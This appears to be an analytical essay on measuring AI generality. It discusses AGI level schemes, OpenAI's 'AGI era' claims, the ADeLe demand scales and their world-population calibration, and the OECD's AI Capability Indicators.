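In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree. Lassiter and Bent report in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the division into narrow and general systems and propose five levels of generality instead. Morris and colleagues use a table with several levels of depth but only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. Suppose one system reaches the 90th percentile on 45% of tasks and another on 5%, and both are at Level 1 on the rest. Both would be Emerging AGI, although the first could do nine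 times as many tasks at an expert level.

Morris and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting that developers publish the mixture of levels a model reaches. A developer could report the share of tasks on which a model passes the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. Readers could then see how broad the model's abilities are without anyone having to set a threshold for "general".

### OpenAI's "AGI era"

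OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that executives thought the launch could mark the moment when AI equals human capabilities. In the remarks that she and other journalists reported, no one specified which humans.

In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) connects the claim to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify which humans either. They could be the people who now do each job, the best of those people, or an average adult who has never tried it. Morris and colleagues think the charter's definition best matches their Level 4. To meet that level, GPT-6 Astra would have to reach the 99th percentile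 of skilled adults on most tasks.

Brockman did not claim to have met any such threshold. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Outside researchers in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that GPT-6 Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. Better test conditions could settle that dispute, but they would not show whether the model meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. To show that, OpenAI would have to choose a sample of jobs, compare the model with people who do them, and specify how many of those people it must outperform. OpenAI's GDPval test already compares models with professionals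 from 44 occupations, so OpenAI could use those professionals as the comparison group.

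## Scales calibrated to the world population

The definitions of general AI compare systems with skilled adults, high-school graduates or "well-educated" people. Romero and colleagues propose comparing them with everyone alive instead. They would describe a question by the share of the world's people who could answer it, and an AI system by how rare its ability is among them. Scores on different tests would be comparable because the reference population would always be the same.

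Nobody can test everyone in the world, so the proposal combines existing scales for rating how demanding a question is with estimates of how many people could meet each level of demand.

### Rating questions by their demands

The scales come from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each test question from 0 to 5+ on 18 demands. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two are other sources of difficulty, namely volume, which depends on how long a competent person needs for the task, and atypicality, which depends on how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere.

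A question can be demanding in one respect and trivial in another. In a false-belief story, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader must work out where Sally will look for it. The question may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Each demand has a written rubric with three sample questions per level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 AI benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of the questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs well, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is considered good. People who had not worked on the project might agree with GPT-4o less.

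To measure a model's logical reasoning, for example, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than logical reasoning. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences.

Ability measured this way depends much less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. If the testers had included each of the hardest questions 500 times, its average score would have fallen below 40%, but its measured ability would still have been 4.3.

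In a revised version of the study, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) show how the scales can explain results that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model solved 90.5% of the problems in GSM8K but only 13.3% of those in OlymMATH Hard, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability on the three reasoning scales was between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires at most 2 on these scales, while OlymMATH Hard problems require around 4 and sometimes 5.

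The ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Given one question a model gets right and one it gets wrong, a predictor based on the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time. On benchmarks the predictor had not been trained on, the figure was 75%, still better than the two alternatives the researchers tried.

### From a share of people to a level

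ADeLe's levels were already loosely connected to human populations. In the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 roughly correspond to elementary, middle-school, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues looked at statistics on how many people reach each stage and estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l. They used the same rule of thumb for the other scales and left proper calibration to later work.

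Romero and colleagues attempt that calibration. If p is the share of all living people who would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

Each step up in level divides the share of people who can answer a question by the base B. With B = 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question.

The paper also uses a second formula, which it attributes to the original ADeLe study:

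L = log_B(√B ÷ p)

The square root adds exactly half a level to every question. If 3% of people can answer a question and B = 10, the first formula puts it at level 1.52 and the second at 2.02. Romero and colleagues call questions from level 0 up to 1 "common" (10–100% of people can answer them), from 1 up to 2 "uncommon" (1–10%), and from 2 up to 3 "rare" (0.1–1%). A question that 3% can answer is uncommon, so only the first formula matches these bands.

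The first formula also assigns level 0 to a question that everyone answers correctly, whereas the second assigns it 0.5. This matters because Romero and colleagues want a ratio scale, which needs a true zero.

The square root probably comes from another rule in the ADeLe study, which sets a question's level at the highest l for which at least 95% of random samples of 10^l people would include someone who answers it correctly. "Highest" must be a mistake for "lowest", because larger samples are always more likely to include a correct answer. At level 3, where each sample has 1,000 people, the rule requires that about one person in 334 can answer correctly. The formula with the square root gives one in 316, which is nearly the same.

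The rules therefore disagree about what a level means:

| Rule, with B = 10 | Level of a question that 3% can answer | People who can answer a level 3 question |
|---|---|---|
| −log_B(p) | 1.52 | 1 in 1,000 |
| log_B(√B ÷ p) | 2.02 | 1 in 316 |
| ADeLe's rule of thumb, one in 10^(l−1) | 2.52 | 1 in 100 |

Anyone who reports a level on this scale needs to specify the formula, since the choice can change the share of people tenfold.

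### Asking language models about the world

Romero and colleagues started with five collections of questions for which they had human success rates. They kept only questions that can be answered from text alone:

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, an international school survey | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in reading, mathematics and science |
| TIMSS, another school survey | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 in mathematics and science |
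| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Mostly young volunteers online, many of them American | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 British adults, recruited at ages 40–69 | 13, with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401 |

None of these groups resembles the world's population, so the researchers asked five language models (GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3) to adjust the success rates. In each prompt, they described the people tested, gave the question and the group's success rate, and asked what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar exam conditions. They told the model to consider age, health, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school. They wrote 27 versions of each prompt to see whether the wording mattered.

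In one PISA question, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that links the length of his steps to the number he takes per minute. 19% of them answered correctly. Most adults left school long ago and many never studied algebra, so a model might estimate that 6% of the world population would answer correctly. With B = 10, the question would then be at level 1.22.

The idea is reasonable, because language models have learned a lot about schools, countries and age groups from their training text. Statisticians make a similar adjustment when they reweight an unrepresentative survey, but they use measured results for each group. The model instead has to estimate how groups that never took the test would have scored.

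### Does the adjustment help?

The researchers could not check the world estimates, but they could test the method on a smaller problem. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as men or the pupils of one country, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the same test. They also calculated how close the subgroup's own figures were without any adjustment:

| Test | Method | Average error, in percentage points | Correlation with the true rates |
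|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | Adjusted by a language model | 3.0–4.3 | 0.92–0.98 |
| ICAR | Unadjusted | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| PISA | Adjusted by a language model | 8.7–11.2 | 0.76–0.83 |
| TIMSS | Adjusted by a language model | 12.1–16.4 | 0.53–0.71 |
| TIMSS | Unadjusted | 12.9 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models reduced the average error by between a third and just over half. All five also ranked the questions by difficulty slightly more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.91–0.97, compared with 0.89 for the unadjusted figures.

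On TIMSS, the adjustment mostly made the estimates less accurate. The adjusted figures from DeepSeek and GPT-5 had slightly smaller average errors than one country's unadjusted results, but those from the other three models had larger errors. All five models' figures were also worse than the unadjusted results at ranking the questions by international difficulty.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the unadjusted correlation averages separate figures for each country, while the models' correlations seem to pool predictions from many countries, which can lower them. But Romero and colleagues also looked at the models' results country by country, and these were no better. The correlation averaged about 0.59, still well below 0.83, in a group made up largely of Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. It averaged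 about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia.

Romero and colleagues argue that the method's errors therefore follow a pattern, with accuracy falling as countries become culturally more distant from the models' training data. They may be right about the cause, but a predictable failure outside the West is still a serious problem for a scale based on the world population. The five English-speaking countries named above have only about 5% of the world's people.

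The average error also overstates the method's precision on hard questions. If a model's estimate is three percentage points too low, the level changes by less than 0.02 when the true share is 80%, but when the true share is 4%, the model estimates 1% and the level rises from 1.4 to 2.0. The scale is meant to distinguish one person in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but an error of three points is many times larger than either share.

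### How far the world estimates differ

The paper also reports "errors" for its world estimates, which are the differences between those estimates and the results of the people tested. They aren't errors in the usual sense, because nobody knows the true rates for the world. The estimates should differ from the results, since the people tested were not typical of the world population.

These figures show how much the models disagree. On the UK Biobank questions, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the volunteers' results by 18 points on average, and Grok's by 41. If 60% of the volunteers had answered a question correctly and both models estimated that the world population would do worse, typical estimates would be 42% from DeepSeek and 19% from Grok. On TIMSS, the average difference ranged from 9 points for DeepSeek to 45 for Llama 4 and GPT-4.1. At least some of the models must be far from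 the truth, but the study can't determine which ones.

The sources also have very unequal weight. About three-quarters or more of each model's world estimates are for questions in ReliabilityBench, which only 189 people took. Even if all 189 had attempted the same question, the lowest success rate above zero would have been one in 189, which is level 2.3. School tests have larger samples, but a question that only one pupil in 1,000 can answer is of little use in them. The human data therefore provide little direct evidence about levels 3 to 5.

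### What level 3 means after recalibration

With the world estimates in hand, Romero and colleagues checked whether success really becomes ten times rarer with each ADeLe level. For each group of demands, they took the questions on which that demand was the highest or tied for highest. They converted the estimated shares into levels using B = 10, averaged these at each rated level, and fitted a straight line. If the line has slope m, the base that fits the data is

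B = 10^m

A slope of 1 would confirm the original base of 10. The slopes ranged from 1.50 for volume to 0.10 for spatial reasoning, except for understanding other minds, which had a negative slope. These slopes give bases of about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension.

Under the simple formula, a level 3 question has a share of 1 ÷ B³. For volume this is 1 ÷ 32³, or about one person in 33,000, and for knowledge it is 1 ÷ 5.08³, or about one in 130. Level 3 would therefore stand for a share about 250 times smaller on the volume scale than on the knowledge scale.

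But a line has a starting point as well as a slope, and the bases leave it out. The researchers' formula for converting shares into levels also includes the extra half level. Including both changes the results considerably:

| Demand | Base | Share at level 3, from the base alone | Share at level 3, from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2,300 |
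| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 270 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |

The fitted lines put volume and attention close together at level 3, while the bases suggest a sixfold difference. When each ability has a different base, readers may compare numbers that are not comparable. A tester who wants comparable scales would do better to convert each rated level into a share with the fitted line, then report every share in the same base.

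Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge scale well calibrated and see no need to change its base. Their judgment seems generous, because a base of 5 instead of 10 makes success at level 3 about eight times as common.

Some of the other results make little sense as descriptions of people. On the fitted line for spatial reasoning, about 2.8% of people could answer a question at level 1, which the rubric calls "very low", and 1.1% could answer one at level 5, so the scale hardly distinguishes its easiest questions from its hardest. For understanding other minds, the negative slope means that more people would succeed on questions at higher levels. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, they suggest moving the existing questions to lower levels and writing harder ones.

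The language models' own difficulties may have affected the estimates. At one point the paper attributes the high base for volume to how language models cope with longer text, although the base is supposed to describe people. A model that does poorly on long tasks might also overestimate how hard they are for people. Testing people on the same questions would show whether it does.

### Rarity and difficulty

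Even with perfect data, the scale would measure how rare an ability is, which is not always how difficult it is to acquire. Iceland has about 390,000 people. If all of them and nobody else could answer a question about local customs, that question would be at level 4.3 with B = 10. It would rank above a graduate chemistry question that one person in 10,000 could answer, although an Icelandic ten-year-old would find the customs question easy.

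Schooling has the same effect on a much larger scale. An adult who never learned fractions will fail a question that most twelve-year-olds elsewhere can answer, however well that adult reasons. If more children went to school, the question's level would fall even though the question stayed the same. The models are prompted to take education into account, which is correct for estimating how many people would succeed, but the level then reflects access to education as well as difficulty.

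A level also can't be read as a percentile rank. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, each about a different trade and each answerable by one person in 1,000, which puts every question at level 3. If each person knows only one trade, everyone scores one out of 1,000. A model that answers half the questions would outscore everyone, but "level 3" sounds as if one person in 1,000 could match it. The level would be much closer to a rank for an ability where the same people succeed on all the hard questions, as may be roughly true of mental arithmetic.

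Romero and colleagues recognise that their reference population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so a system can reach "human level" more easily than if the standard were healthy, educated adults. They also recognise that large countries such as India and China can outweigh small ones. They reply that the choice of reference matters little once the scale is fixed, because testers can then place any group on it, much as they can measure anyone's foot in units based on the average foot. This is a good answer if the unit is stable and accurately measured, but the fitted bases are not yet either.

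The proposal still improves on "human level" because it specifies which people AI is compared with and gives separate results for reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. Once the scales are reliable, testers could also apply them to new benchmarks without recruiting people each time.

In principle, the scale also extends above the best human. There are about 8.2 billion people, so a question that exactly one of them can answer is at level 9.9 with B = 10. Higher levels correspond to less than one living person. A tester could assign them only by extrapolating from easier questions, because a question that nobody can answer has a share of zero, which gives an infinite level. Without extrapolation, every unsolved problem would be at that same level, however hard it is.

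The most useful next step would be to give some of these questions to a random sample of adults in several large countries, including people with little schooling. Even a few thousand participants could show whether the estimates for common and uncommon questions are roughly right. Checking level 4 directly would take far more people, because only about one person in 10,000 could answer such a question.

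### Levels described in words

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that also runs PISA, took a different approach with its AI Capability Indicators, which it published in 2025 to help governments follow AI without having to interpret test scores. Six of the nine indicators cover language, dealing with other people, solving problems, creativity, judging one's own and others' reasoning, and learning and remembering facts. The other three cover sight, handling objects and the intelligence of robots. ADeLe has no scales for these three because it currently covers only tasks in text.

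Each indicator has five levels, described in words. In the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Experts assign the highest level at which the best systems perform reliably, using test results where they exist and their own judgement otherwise. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine indicators could serve as a standard for human-level general intelligence.

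A written description is easier for a minister to use than "level 3.4 with base 5", and it doesn't require estimates for billions of untested people, but it is harder to check. The ADeLe Team, which built the rival scales, objects that experts assign the OECD's levels instead of deriving them from systems' results. In the team's view, Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework also lacks general scales. The OECD acknowledges that its scales are inconsistent about whether they compare AI with average people or experts. Its published ratings date from November 2024, so they are far out of date for current systems.

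The two approaches can also rank the same task very differently, because the OECD orders its levels by how difficult tasks are for AI. Unfolding a T-shirt would be close to zero on a scale of rarity among people, since nearly everyone can do it, but much higher on a scale of difficulty for machines, since robots have only recently begun to manage it. Rarity shows better how exceptional an ability would be in a person, while difficulty for machines shows better which kinds of work AI can't yet do. The OECD has since used its indicators for the second purpose, in a framework that, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, compares AI's level on the nine indicators with the requirements of different occupations.
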